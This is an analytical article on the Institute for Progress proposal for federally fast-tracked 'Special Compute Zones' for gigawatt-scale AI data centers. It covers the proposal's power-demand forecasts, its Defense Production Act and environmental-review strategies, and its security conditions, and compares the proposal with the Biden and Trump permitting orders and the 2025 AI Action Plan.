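# Special Compute Zones: the Institute for Progress proposal for fast-tracked AI clusters in the United States

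## The 2024 forecasts behind the proposal

Special Compute Zones are proposed regions of the United States where the federal government would speed up permits, equipment and finance for very large AI data centers and require strong security from the companies in return. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C., sketched the idea in October 2024 and set it out in full in February 2025. They envisioned installations of at least 5 gigawatts (GW). One large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW, and the largest AI installations of the time drew about 0.1 GW.

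The Institute for Progress (IFP) opened in January 2022. In *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), it described its mission as speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". Open Philanthropy recommended $9.3 million in grants to IFP over three years in *Institute for Progress General Support 2023*. According to IFP's staff pages, Fist is a former machine-learning engineer who also worked for an AI hardware company, and Datta is a lawyer who once worked for a senator.

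The zones come out of a series of papers that the Institute for Progress announced on June 10, 2024, in *Compute in America* (2024). The series had three goals: to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, to power it with new energy technologies, and to develop the security needed to protect the results. Brian Potter, a structural engineer who writes on construction, wrote the first paper, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024). Fist and Datta wrote the other two. *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (2024) contains their forecasts, and *A Policy Playbook* (2025) contains their legal and financial plan.

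### Compute, power and environmental review

"Compute" means the computation that goes into an AI model and, more loosely, the chips that perform it. Developers first use it to train a model, adjusting the model's internal numbers over weeks or months on huge quantities of data. They then use it to run the model each time a customer asks something, which the industry calls inference. Training takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so developers link them into a cluster, a group of computers that can work on one task and may span several data centers. Running a model takes only tens of chips at a time. These can be older chips, and they work best near the customer. A training cluster can be built anywhere with land, electricity and skilled people, so a government could hope to steer it into a zone.

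Data centers need steady electricity. A data center may draw nearly the same load every hour of the year, whereas a factory's demand rises and falls with its orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Engineers call power that is available at all hours "firm"; solar and wind are not firm without storage. A builder can buy power from the local utility, contract with a particular power plant that delivers over the grid, or generate it on site. On-site generation is called "behind-the-meter" because the power never passes through the public grid.

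Federal help with any of this brings in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they take a major action. The U.S. Code defines such an action as one "subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility" and exempts private projects with little or no federal money or involvement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act*, common triggers include issuing permits and funding infrastructure. A company that builds on private land with its own money may therefore never need a NEPA review, since state and local governments decide most data center siting. If the same company moves to federal land or takes a federal loan, a review usually follows. Two of the main benefits a zone could offer would thus trigger the process that developers want to avoid. Agencies can avoid a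 full study by using a categorical exclusion, which covers a class of actions that an agency has found normally too minor to need one. Congress may change the rules. The Senate voted 73–25 on November 9, 2026 to take up a bill that would tighten review timelines, but the bill was not yet law when Jones (2026) described it six days later in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*.

### From training compute to a 5 GW cluster

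The Institute for Progress reports that the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown roughly fivefold a year for about 15 years, and Fist and Datta start their forecasts from this trend. Chips deliver about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year, and developers spend two to three times more on them. Less precise arithmetic and better software account for the rest. A shortage of training data could break the trend. Text alone would run short, because a training run in 2030 would need about 400 trillion words and the forecast stock is 375 trillion. Fist and Datta expect images, video and machine-generated data to fill the gap.

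Developers can get more training compute without a bigger cluster by training for longer or using the chips more efficiently. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3 on a cluster only six times as fast, because OpenAI trained it for 95 days instead of 15 and got 33% of the chips' theoretical peak performance instead of 20%. Perfect use of the chips would add a factor of 2.5 at most. Extending runs to about 14 months would add a factor of 4.4 over GPT-4, but beyond that length a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Together, these gains multiply to a factor of 11, which covers about a year and a half of growth if compute needs rise fivefold a year (5 to the power of 1.5 is 11.2). Any growth after that has to come from bigger clusters.

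This part of the argument is solid and barely depends on the exact growth rate. The series overview gave a doubling time of six months for compute, which is fourfold growth a year, and at that pace growth by the same factor of 11 takes 21 months. The eventual size of the clusters depends far more on the growth rate. Over six years, compute grows by a factor of about 15,600 at fivefold annual growth and about 4,100 at fourfold.

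Fist and Datta base their forecast of a million-chip, 5 GW cluster on company plans as well as the compute trend. Clusters under construction in late 2024 had around 100,000 chips. Planned clusters had closer to a million and would draw several gigawatts. According to press reports, Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a single supercomputer of up to 5 GW for as early as 2028. Extrapolating the compute trend also gives more than a million chips by 2030.

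The forecast's figures of 5 gigawatts and a million chips are only loosely consistent. Together they imply 5 kilowatts per chip, but the paper's own example of a cluster then under construction, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, had 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips on a little over 100 megawatts, or about 1 kilowatt each. At that rate, a million chips would need little more than 1 GW. To reach 5 GW, developers would have to install several million chips, or chips that each draw several times as much power. The 5 GW figure is better read as the largest plan then known than as something the compute trend implies.

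### The 130 GW forecast

Fist and Datta then estimate power demand for the whole industry, whose data centers they put at around 10 GW worldwide in 2024. They start with 4.8 million AI chips made in 2023, about a fifth of them designed by Google. They assume that production grows 50% a year, a rate they take from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and that a quarter of all chips are retired each year. Each graphics chip is assumed to draw an average of 1,020 watts, including its share of the server around it, and each Google chip 277 watts. They multiply the total by 1.3 to account for cooling and other overhead. They calculate that the world's AI data centers will need 130 GW more power in 2030 than in 2024.

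They list four other estimates alongside it, two based on data from the research firm SemiAnalysis and one from the bank Goldman Sachs.

| Estimate | Basis | Period | Growth in world AI power demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 4.8 million chips in 2023, growing 50% a year | 2024–2030 | 130 GW |
| Chip production, efficiency gains | Same, with the overhead multiplier falling to 1.05 | 2024–2030 | 105 GW |
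| SemiAnalysis | Tracking of individual data centers and chip demand | 2024–2028 | 90 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, efficiency gains | Same, with falling overhead | 2024–2028 | 78 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | Server shipments and demand for compute | 2024–2030 | 20 GW |

By contrast, US electricity generation was forecast to grow by 30 GW by 2030, about 5 GW a year. China had added an average of 50 GW a year since 2010.

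The text puts chip production at "around 40 million" a year by 2030, but 4.8 million growing at 50% for seven years comes to 82 million, passing 40 million between 2028 and 2029. The error seems to be confined to that sentence, because the appendix's inputs do yield about 130 GW when production reaches 82 million. That calculation works year by year and retires a quarter of all chips annually, including new ones. If production reached only 40 million, which means growth of about 35% a year, the same method would give about 67 GW. If production reached 82 million but no chips were retired in their first year, the total would be about 173 GW. The 130 GW estimate therefore depends heavily on one manufacturer's growth forecast, extended a little past the date it covered.

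The comparison with US supply is weaker than the demand forecast. Fist and Datta compare global demand with US supply and conclude that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad, but some of it would have gone abroad anyway to be near its users. The 30 GW figure comes from the US Energy Information Administration's 2021 outlook, which was published before ChatGPT existed and after more than a decade of flat electricity demand. It probably reflects forecasters' low expectations for growth at least as much as limits on what the country could build.

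A fairer test uses American demand. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, cites SemiAnalysis data on more than 80 GW of US data center capacity that could open by 2030. Those sites could use over 800 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 91 GW. That is three times the forecast growth in generation, so there would still be a shortfall, although this count includes data centers of every kind. But under the Goldman Sachs estimate, world demand would grow by only 20 GW, and two-thirds of the expected growth in US generation would cover all of it.

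Potter had already addressed the main reason to side with the low estimate, which is that data centers have defied forecasts before by cutting waste. Their electricity use in the United States stayed flat for ten years after 2007, even as worldwide internet traffic rose more than twentyfold. Potter replies in the Institute for Progress paper that the best operators have little waste left to cut, because only about a tenth of their power goes to anything but computing. Demand is also growing faster than internet traffic did, with leading AI models needing four to seven times more computation every year.

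### Why builders want power soon, at almost any price

Electricity is the bottleneck in this account, even though it is a small part of a data center's cost. The 2025 Institute for Progress paper calculates the share for one Nvidia H100 chip. A data center of H100s cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. The chip draws 700 watts at full power. At 80% of that, plus a quarter for overhead, average use is also 700 watts, or 6,132 kilowatt-hours a year. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $552 a year, about 5% of the yearly capital cost.

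That sum leaves out everything in the server except the chip. With the October paper's 1,020 watts per chip and overhead factor of 1.3, the bill is about $1,045, or 9%. In *Compute in America*, a talk on the series, Datta (2025) used a figure of less than 10% of total cost.

Either number gives builders a reason to pay more for power that arrives sooner. If the price of electricity doubled, the owner of an H100 would pay $552 more a year, which is what the owner loses in capital cost when the chip sits idle for 18 days. It is therefore rational to pay twice the going rate to get power a month earlier, and irrational to rely on cheap solar power without batteries to keep the chips running overnight. Builders have already paid extra for speed. CSIS notes that when Elon Musk's company xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented mobile gas generators that cost far more to run per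 unit of power than a large plant.

The grid could not supply power that quickly. A new transmission line took ten years on average, and the US built about 500 miles of new line in 2023, down from 4,000 in 2013. Power projects with 1,570 GW of generating capacity were waiting for a connection, more than all existing US plants combined, and developers typically withdraw over 70% of such projects. Fist and Datta therefore recommend generating power on site, starting with gas turbines and adding small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants within a few years. They concede that on-site power also has problems. Some states require a company to register as a utility before it can generate power, and opponents of Amazon's deal with a nuclear plant argued that such arrangements raise costs for everyone else in the area.

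### The case for building at home

This calls for federal action only if it matters where the clusters are built. The Institute for Progress gives three reasons why it does. The first is that whoever can build and use the biggest clusters will capture much of the economic value of AI. But this reason has more to do with who controls the clusters than where they are, because an American company could own or rent a cluster in Abu Dhabi and keep much of the profit. The paper's evidence for an American lead has the same limit. It finds that about 70% of the most compute-intensive models since 2020 were American, but it goes by where the developers had their headquarters, and the chips may have been elsewhere.

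The federal government can more easily supervise how a company trains a powerful model, and who can use it for dangerous purposes, when the training happens in the United States.

The third reason is the risk of theft. Training a model is enormously expensive, but a thief who copies its weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it for comparatively little. Fist and Datta argue that US intelligence agencies have more resources than their counterparts elsewhere and the authority to respond to attacks on sites in the United States. They also say that American AI companies are poorly prepared for state-backed hackers, such as China's, and that competition discourages them from spending enough on defense. Building in the United States would therefore provide little protection by itself, so they want security conditions attached to the help.

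The Institute for Progress feared that the United States was losing its chance to host large AI clusters. In 2024 the data center company Scala proposed a 5 GW campus in Brazil, Microsoft put $1.5 billion into the Emirati AI company G42, and BlackRock was preparing a $30 billion infrastructure fund with an Emirati sovereign wealth fund. By early 2025 the Institute also cited a $140 billion commitment from the state-owned Bank of China to China's AI industry. These cases are not equally strong evidence. Scala's campus was still a proposal, and a fund with Gulf money can build in Texas as well as in the Gulf. The H100 example also suggests that cheap fuel draws developers to the Gulf much less than available capital and a quick power connection do.

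Fist and Datta propose their remedy in two sentences at the end of the Institute for Progress's October paper. They suggest that the federal government could designate "special compute zones", for instance on former coal sites, where it would speed up permits for very large on-site power plants and where companies and governments would jointly finance promising ways of generating power. In return, the government could require every data center in a zone to meet minimum security standards. Fist and Datta add that some steps of this kind were already under consideration, as the White House had met with AI, data center and utility companies in September 2024 and discussed a task force on AI infrastructure and nationwide help with permits. They did not set a minimum size for a zone or name a law under which a president could create one until the February 2025 paper.

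## What the 2025 proposal would do, and whether the law allows it

Fist and Datta published the full plan in early 2025, most likely in February. Their notes cite web pages they opened as late as January 30, and on March 4 Frazier, Fist and colleagues (2025) discussed the newly published paper in *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Fist and Datta wrote the plan for the new Trump administration and kept to steps they believed a president could order without new legislation.

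### Faster power in return for security

Companies that accepted federal help under the Institute for Progress plan would have to protect their models against the best state-backed hackers. Fist and Datta present this trade as a way to correct a market failure. If a foreign government steals a model, the developer loses some business, but the public bears the risk that a hostile military will use the model. The developer therefore has too little incentive to pay for protection, and competition reduces that incentive further. On the Lawfare podcast, Fist said that every company would rather be ahead than be the most secure in America but six months behind.

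Fist and Datta do not estimate what such security would cost or how many months a zone would save. On their figures, each H100 has a capital cost of $11,250 a year, so a million chips waiting for power would cost their owner about $940 million a month. A zone that brought power six months sooner would save about $5.6 billion, before counting lost sales, so a company could spend a lot on security and still save money.

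A company that can get power quickly without federal help can build on private land without accepting any of the conditions attached to a zone. This puts two of the Institute's aims in tension. The Institute also wants Congress to speed up permits for everyone, but the easier it becomes to build through the ordinary route, the less security the government can ask for in a zone.

In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview on the plan, Fist predicted that the most powerful models would probably be stolen eventually, even with strong security. Fist also expected companies to use their newest models internally before release, while fewer people and machines have access to them. Protecting a model during that period would let American developers use it for research and cyber defense before anyone else had it.

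### Finding sites

The plan has five parts: a coordinating official, a review of possible sites, use of the Defense Production Act (DPA), new exclusions from environmental review, and security programs. The official, an "AI data center czar", would need experience in government, energy and business, and would coordinate the Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior.

The review would list federal land, existing nuclear sites and coal plants due to close. Local governments have less control over federal land, and old power plants already have transmission lines. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version by Fist, gives two reasons for concentrating on a few regions: fewer parties have to agree, and companies can share the cost of power infrastructure.

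The coal plants due to retire are small compared with a 5 GW zone. Owners planned to retire 74 plants with 35 GW of total capacity by the end of 2029. That is enough on paper for seven zones, but the plants average less than half a gigawatt each, so one zone would need the equivalent of about ten. In the 2025 talk on the Institute for Progress series, Datta pointed to an Energy Department program that can lend money to convert such plants to other fuels, including natural gas. Conversion would preserve the grid connections, but a zone would still need several sites or a lot of new generation.

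Fist and Datta assume that each group of three geothermal wells produces 10 MW. One well carries cold water down into hot, fractured rock, and the other two bring the heated water up to drive a turbine. At that rate, 5 GW would take 500 groups, or 1,500 wells. Oil and gas companies drilled far more than that in each major American shale region over five years, and about 61% of the industry's workers have skills that transfer directly to geothermal work.

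By this calculation, the country has enough drilling crews, but the wells might not work as well as assumed, and manufacturers might not be able to supply the turbines. Fervo, a leading geothermal company, had demonstrated 3.5 MW at its first site, less than a thousandth of what a zone needs. Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House work on President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, told ChinaTalk that this kind of geothermal power would most realistically arrive after 2028.

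### Moving zones to the front of the queue

The DPA dates from 1950 and gives the president two powers that matter here. One is the power under Title I to prioritize orders. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, federal agencies can give an order a priority rating, and the supplier must then put it ahead of lower-rated and unrated work. Fist and Datta would use ratings for gas turbines, high-voltage transformers and switchgear (equipment that controls and cuts off current). The ratings would extend to parts and materials, so a transformer maker could also get its steel sooner.

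GE Vernova had reportedly sold out of turbines beyond 2030. If a zone's order with the company receives a rating, the zone gets the next suitable turbine, and a utility that had already ordered one waits. Manufacturers would still have to expand to increase the supply. Della Rocca suggested loan guarantees to help transformer makers do so, and Title III of the DPA allows the president to offer loans and purchase commitments for such expansion, as well as for power plants.

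### Who pays when a new reactor costs more than planned

Fist and Datta want federal loans because of what they call the cost of uncertainty, the extra return that investors demand when nobody can predict a project's costs or delays. Technology companies usually support new power plants by agreeing to buy their electricity. Such an agreement promises income once the plant runs, but it does not fund construction or settle who pays if costs rise.

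The paper's example is NuScale, the first company with a US-approved design for a small modular reactor, a type that a factory can build in sections. A group of Utah utilities agreed to buy 26% of a planned plant's output at $59 per megawatt-hour. Materials and borrowing then became more expensive, and NuScale asked the group to take 80% at $89. The group refused, and the project collapsed. (The paper gives these prices per kilowatt-hour, a misprint that makes them a thousand times too high.) The Institute for Progress's October 2024 paper adds that the government had committed $1.4 billion to the project.

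NuScale is better evidence for sharing costs than for faster permits, because inflation and interest rates caused the price increase. It also suggests that AI companies could finance plants that utilities cannot. The rejected price was $89 per megawatt-hour, or 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Fist and Datta assume an AI data center pays 9 cents. At that price, the data center's yearly electricity bill is about 5% of its yearly capital cost.

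Federal loans often arrive too late to help with early risks. The Energy Department's Loan Programs Office can finance new kinds of reactor, but it cannot pay out money until the NEPA review is complete, which in effect means waiting until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues a license. By then a developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on design, soil tests and parts that take years to make. If the license never comes, the developer bears the whole loss, even for costs the loan could have covered.

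Fist and Datta propose that the department create a categorical exclusion for early work with little or no physical effect. The office could then pay out a loan in stages, such as when the developer finishes the design, tests the site or orders parts. If the project failed, the government would share the loss. The Interior Department already has an exclusion for routine financial transactions, and the 2023 Fiscal Responsibility Act lets agencies adopt each other's exclusions. An exclusion could save a lot of time. The Institute cites a federal audit that found full environmental studies took an average of 4.6 years, while the Energy Department typically needed a day or two to apply an exclusion.

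Using categorical exclusions is one of the most practical parts of the plan, because NEPA's rules already provide for them. Design work and soil tests fit an exclusion easily. Buying reactor parts is harder to defend, since a government that has paid for them has less reason to reject the plant. Exclusions cannot cover a whole zone, because a 5 GW cluster with its own power plants is too large to count as a minor action.

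### Going around environmental review

Fist and Datta return to the DPA for the cluster itself. Datta said on the podcast with Frazier and colleagues that priority orders probably would not trigger NEPA, but loans might. The plan therefore lists several ways to shorten, keep secret or avoid the NEPA review of a DPA loan.

The most ambitious part of the proposal relies on a clause that allows lending under Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Fist and Datta think this clause probably covers procedural duties such as NEPA review, and might even override state and local rules such as zoning. They say courts have read similar clauses broadly, but they name no case that applied this one to NEPA. "Limitations" could easily mean limits on the size and terms of federal loans, rather than every procedure an agency must follow. They also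 concede that DPA projects have gone through NEPA review so far, and that federal regulations require it.

On the podcast, Datta predicted that courts would uphold the clause because Congress had delegated broad power in national defense, where the president already has authority of his own. Datta cited Justice Neil Gorsuch's reasoning in *Gundy v. United States*, a 2019 case about how much power Congress may delegate. Gorsuch's opinion was a dissent that called for tighter limits on delegation, so it gives limited support for a reading this broad.

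NEPA's emergency provision has a firmer precedent. It allowed an agency to make other arrangements for review after consulting the White House Council on Environmental Quality, and the Defense Department used it during the Gulf War crisis in 1990. But a court may doubt that a construction program planned over five years is an emergency.

The plan's use of secrecy suits the zones even less well. It would restrict access to reviews of classified projects so that opponents had less to use in court. Fist and Datta cite *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case, as a sign that judges may limit the remedies for NEPA violations when national security is at stake, but the case was mainly about disclosure. The Navy would not say whether it planned to store nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, and the Court held that it did not have to publish a study that would reveal the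 answer. The Court allowed for a secret study for the Navy's own use. A commercial data center that its owner has announced to investors would be hard to classify in the same way.

The Endangered Species Act contains the clearest exemption. If the secretary of defense finds that national security requires a project, it can proceed regardless of its effect on protected species. The exemption does not remove the need for NEPA review, water permits or a nuclear license.

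Datta told ChinaTalk that an agency might still conduct a review before leasing federal land, and would use the national-security provisions mainly to reduce the risk of lawsuits. Fist's shorter version goes further and proposes using the "without regard" clause to waive NEPA for high-priority facilities.

Della Rocca warned in the same interview that anything short of an airtight legal case makes lawsuits more likely, and that a judge can halt construction while a case continues. This is a serious problem for a plan meant to reduce uncertainty. In an example from Datta's talk, the Cardinal-Hickory Creek transmission line in the Midwest had its main approvals by 2020, but lawsuits helped delay its completion until 2024. An investor may prefer a two-year review that will stand up in court to a waiver that no court has tested.

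### The law since early 2025

The White House withdrew the Council on Environmental Quality's NEPA regulations within weeks of the plan's publication. Those regulations contained the emergency and secrecy provisions that Fist and Datta cite, so an agency now needs similar authority in its own rules. Datta noted at the time that the agencies' rules remained in force. Della Rocca added that NEPA itself still required agencies to study environmental effects, and that courts might look to decades of past practice to interpret that requirement.

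A Supreme Court decision in May 2025 helped builders more directly. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a planned 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah. The Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of NEPA reviews, and held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate oil drilling and refining projects. Opponents of a zone would find it harder to overturn an ordinary review. The decision does not allow an agency to skip the review, and it weakens the case for doing so because ordinary reviews are now more likely to survive a lawsuit.

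The DPA became less dependable over the same period. Most of its powers, including priority orders, expired on September 30, 2025. Agencies could not make new DPA awards during the lapse, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. Congress revived the law in November, but only until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Service reported in February 2026 that Congress had extended it to September 30, 2026.

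Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. But extensions of a few months are a poor basis for a turbine order due in 2030. The government continued to announce DPA spending after the September 2026 date, including up to $150 million in Title III money for oil refineries on October 8, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). These plans suggest that officials still considered Title III available, but they do not establish that Congress had extended the law again.

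The spending also supports an old worry about the DPA. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties use the law to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Later that month the administration put DPA money into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Power plants fit the law fairly easily, because its definition of national defense includes energy production. Deciding who gets them first is harder. When ChinaTalk's host asked what would stop a president from giving every gas turbine to a political ally, Datta suggested that Congress add safeguards when it renewed the law.

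### What companies would have to do in return

Fist and Datta name seven existing sets of standards that companies in a zone should meet.

| Standard | Issuer or program | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, Level 3 | Defense Department | Protect sensitive unclassified data at defense contractors from state-backed hackers |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Limit each user to the data and systems a task requires |
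| FedRAMP, High level | Federal cloud security program | Protect highly sensitive unclassified data in the cloud |
| Secure Software Development Framework | NIST, the federal standards agency | Reduce weaknesses in software |
| AI supplement to that framework | NIST | Add practices for powerful AI models |
| SP 800-171 | NIST | Protect sensitive unclassified data outside government |
| FIPS 140-3 | NIST | Secure hardware that processes and protects sensitive data |

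An inspector could check whether a company meets much of this list, but Fist and Datta say the standards would not be enough against the most capable attackers. They want intelligence agencies to help by advising on the design of data centers, screening staff, tracking shipments of equipment and staging attacks to find weaknesses. On staff screening, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, objected that American AI companies depend on Chinese researchers and could not function if the FBI had to investigate each of those researchers.

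The October 2024 paper set a clearer goal, using a scale from the research organization RAND. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend, and SL5 might stop the most capable states in an operation costing up to $1 billion. The Institute for Progress chose SL4, which should withstand those states' routine operations, as the target for the next clusters. It considered SL4 ambitious but probably attainable, and wanted SL5-style protection to follow. The 2025 plan calls for companies to defend against "the most sophisticated attackers", which sounds closer to SL5, and does not repeat the SL4 target.

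Some of the necessary technology was also not ready. The Institute for Progress told the White House in March 2025 that confidential computing, which protects data while chips are processing it, worked for a rack of servers but was not yet robust enough for a whole cluster. The institute proposed a pilot data center to develop better protection.

The conditions were therefore too vague to enforce as written. A contract could require the named certifications, but to require that a company be safe from China, it would need to set a security level, a deadline, a test and a penalty. The plan specifies none of these for that goal, which is the most important one. Fist and Datta cite a useful precedent in the CHIPS and Science Act, which lets the Commerce Department reclaim subsidies from chipmakers that break their security commitments. Loans paid out in stages would offer similar leverage, because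 the government could withhold the next payment until a company passed a simulated attack. Priority orders are harder to use this way because the government has already delivered its side of the exchange once the turbines are running. It would need a separate contract with penalties before it issued the rating.

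## What federal policy adopted and left out, 2025 to 2026

President Biden ordered a version of the exchange on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office and shortly before Fist and Datta published their full plan. Under *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), companies would get federal land and quicker permits for data centers able to train the most advanced models. In return, they would bring new clean power, protect the models they built there and let the government test them.

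### Biden's order

The Departments of Defense and Energy had until February 28, 2025 to find at least three sites each, until March 31 to invite bids and until June 30 to pick winners. Agencies would try to issue every permit by the end of 2025. The winners would aim to start building by January 1, 2026, and to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. The Defense Department would study the environmental effects of AI data centers in general, so that agencies could save time by reusing the study in each site's review.

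A company had to secure enough new clean power to match its data center's use hour by hour. A solar farm without storage would not meet this requirement, even if it produced enough electricity over the year. Gas plants counted only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. Companies also had to pay for nearly everything, including the environmental reviews and a market rent for the land. Agencies would check whether existing loan programs could help, but Biden offered no new money. Fist and Datta, by contrast, wanted the government to share the risk of building new kinds of power plant.

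The leases were to require tenants to follow security standards chosen by NIST. These would cover cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and would protect model weights as well as buildings and equipment. Tenants would also report their investors, and the Defense and Energy Departments could limit the role of anyone they considered a security risk. The Defense Department had a year to write stricter rules for computer hardware on its sites, using the "high-impact" level of the federal cloud security program and setting penalties for violations. The Energy Department would impose much the same rules on its own land, as far as the law allowed.

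Tenants had many obligations besides security. They had to plan to use American-made chips, offer spare computing capacity to startups and give the government access to their models for national-security work. Together, these demands made the offer less attractive to a company that could build on private land, though each may have been reasonable on its own.

### The Institute's three complaints

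Fist and Datta wrote in the Institute for Progress plan that Biden had taken many of the basic steps, and they asked President Trump for a new order to fill three gaps. They objected that Biden's order had no full plan for permits and no answer to equipment shortages, excluded ordinary gas power, and set security requirements that were too weak.

Fist and Datta had a point about permits. Biden's order gave agencies deadlines, dedicated staff and a shared environmental study, but none of this would stop a lawsuit from delaying a project after approval. Their complaint about equipment is only partly fair. The order told the Energy Department to publish yearly forecasts of transformer supply and demand, and to consider buying transformers and reselling them later, so that manufacturers could expand with less risk. This might have increased the supply, whereas the priority orders that Fist and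 Datta wanted would mainly have changed who got the equipment first. But Biden's order did nothing about the shortage of gas turbines, which worried them most.

Their objection to the clean-power rule was about timing. They estimated that an efficient gas plant could take as little as three years to build, while small reactors and advanced geothermal plants would take longer. Even Della Rocca, who led the work on Biden's order, did not expect advanced geothermal power before 2028. A company trying to open a data center by the end of 2027 would have depended largely on solar power with batteries, or on clean projects that already had a grid connection agreement but no buyer. The order directed agencies to look for sites near such projects.

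The plan also identifies a financial risk in building gas plants. A gas plant takes closer to 20 years to pay for itself, but AI chips last about four. Each time the owner replaces the chips, it can install the new ones where power is cheaper, and the plant may lose its customer. Most large AI developers had also promised to cut their emissions sharply by 2030. These are good reasons for a company to be cautious about gas, but they do not justify a federal rule against it when speed is the goal.

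The security complaint applies almost equally to the Institute's proposal, which also relied on existing standards and set no test. Biden's order at least set a deadline for new hardware rules and provided for penalties. The Institute's main addition was direct help from the intelligence agencies.

### Trump's order and the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order covers much smaller projects. An AI data center qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, a fiftieth of the Institute's minimum. Power lines, pipelines and factories that make chips, turbines or transformers can also qualify, for instance if the main backer has committed at least $500 million or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates the project. Much of the help is available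 on both private and federal land. Because the order applies almost everywhere instead of in designated zones, it gives up the advantages of concentrating on a few regions.

Trump ordered the Commerce Department to start a financial support program, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The order also makes this support less likely to trigger an environmental review under NEPA. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that they do not control the project enough for NEPA to apply. A $100 billion campus could then take $49 billion in federal loans without a NEPA review, unless it also needed federal land or a major federal permit. Fist and Datta had hoped to achieve something similar with an untested clause in the Defense Production Act. Trump's approach has a firmer basis because it starts from NEPA's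 own definition of a federal action, but a court could still reject the 50% threshold.

Other parts of the order use ordinary administrative tools where the Institute had suggested national-security exemptions. For endangered species, agencies would review the next ten years of common construction work together instead of project by project. The Army would consider a nationwide permit for work in streams and wetlands. The Environmental Protection Agency would look for polluted industrial land that builders could reuse, an idea similar to the Institute's interest in old coal and nuclear sites.

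The order dealt with the complaint about gas by including gas turbines in its list of power equipment, along with coal, nuclear and geothermal plants and other sources that can run on demand. The list omits wind and solar, so it is narrower than the Institute's "all of the above" policy, which included solar power with storage. Support for turbine factories also responds to the equipment shortage, though a new factory takes years to build.

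The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day (archived in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan repeats the order's main ideas: new exclusions from NEPA, sharing of exclusions between agencies, and federal land for data centers and their power plants. It also favors connecting reliable power to the grid quickly and supporting sources such as advanced geothermal and nuclear. It mentions lending and purchasing under Title III of the Defense Production Act for manufacturing technologies, such as those behind drones and robots, but includes no loans or priority orders under the act for data centers.

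| | Institute for Progress proposal | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One "czar" | No single official | No single official |
| Federal land | Review of federal and other sites | At least three sites each from Defense and Energy | Sites from Interior, Energy and Defense |
| NEPA exclusions | New ones for early work; agencies share existing ones | New and shared ones, mainly for federal sites | New and existing ones for any qualifying project |
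| Defense Production Act | Priority orders and loans | Not used | Not used |
| Finance | Federal loans paid in stages | Companies pay; agencies look for usable loan programs | Possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchases |
| Energy sources | All, with gas important at first | New clean power, matched hourly | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other on-demand power |
| Minimum size | 5 GW | None in gigawatts; able to train a leading model | More than 100 megawatts for a data center |
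| Security conditions on companies | Existing standards plus protection against the best attackers | Standards that cover model weights | None |

### What happened to the security conditions

Trump's order ended Biden's security terms without replacing them. It mentions security several times but never requires a company to protect its models. Instead, security is a reason for a company to receive help. A transformer factory, for example, can qualify because it "protects national security". The Defense Department must consider security when it leases land on military bases, but the order lets the department decide what that means.

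*America's AI Action Plan* sounds closer to the original exchange because it puts permits and security in the same heading, which ends "while Guaranteeing Security". The actions under that heading are about equipment and are meant to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI data centers and the power and telecommunications systems that serve them. This could prevent sabotage through a compromised part, but it does much less to stop a hacker or a dishonest employee from copying model weights, the theft Fist and Datta most wanted to prevent.

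Another part of the plan does address theft. It calls for defense, intelligence and other agencies to work with leading AI developers against hackers and insiders, much as the Institute had proposed, but does not make any permit or loan depend on a company's cooperation. The plan also calls for new standards so that data centers that the military and intelligence agencies use can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This goal is about as ambitious as any the Institute had for the zones. Companies could adopt the same standards for commercial clusters, but the plan does not require this.

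The administration was also trying to remove conditions on funding under the CHIPS and Science Act, which Fist and Datta had used as their precedent for tying subsidies to security. The Action Plan directs the Commerce Department to remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from projects funded under that law. It does not list security among those requirements, but an administration trying to remove conditions there was unlikely to add new ones for data centers.

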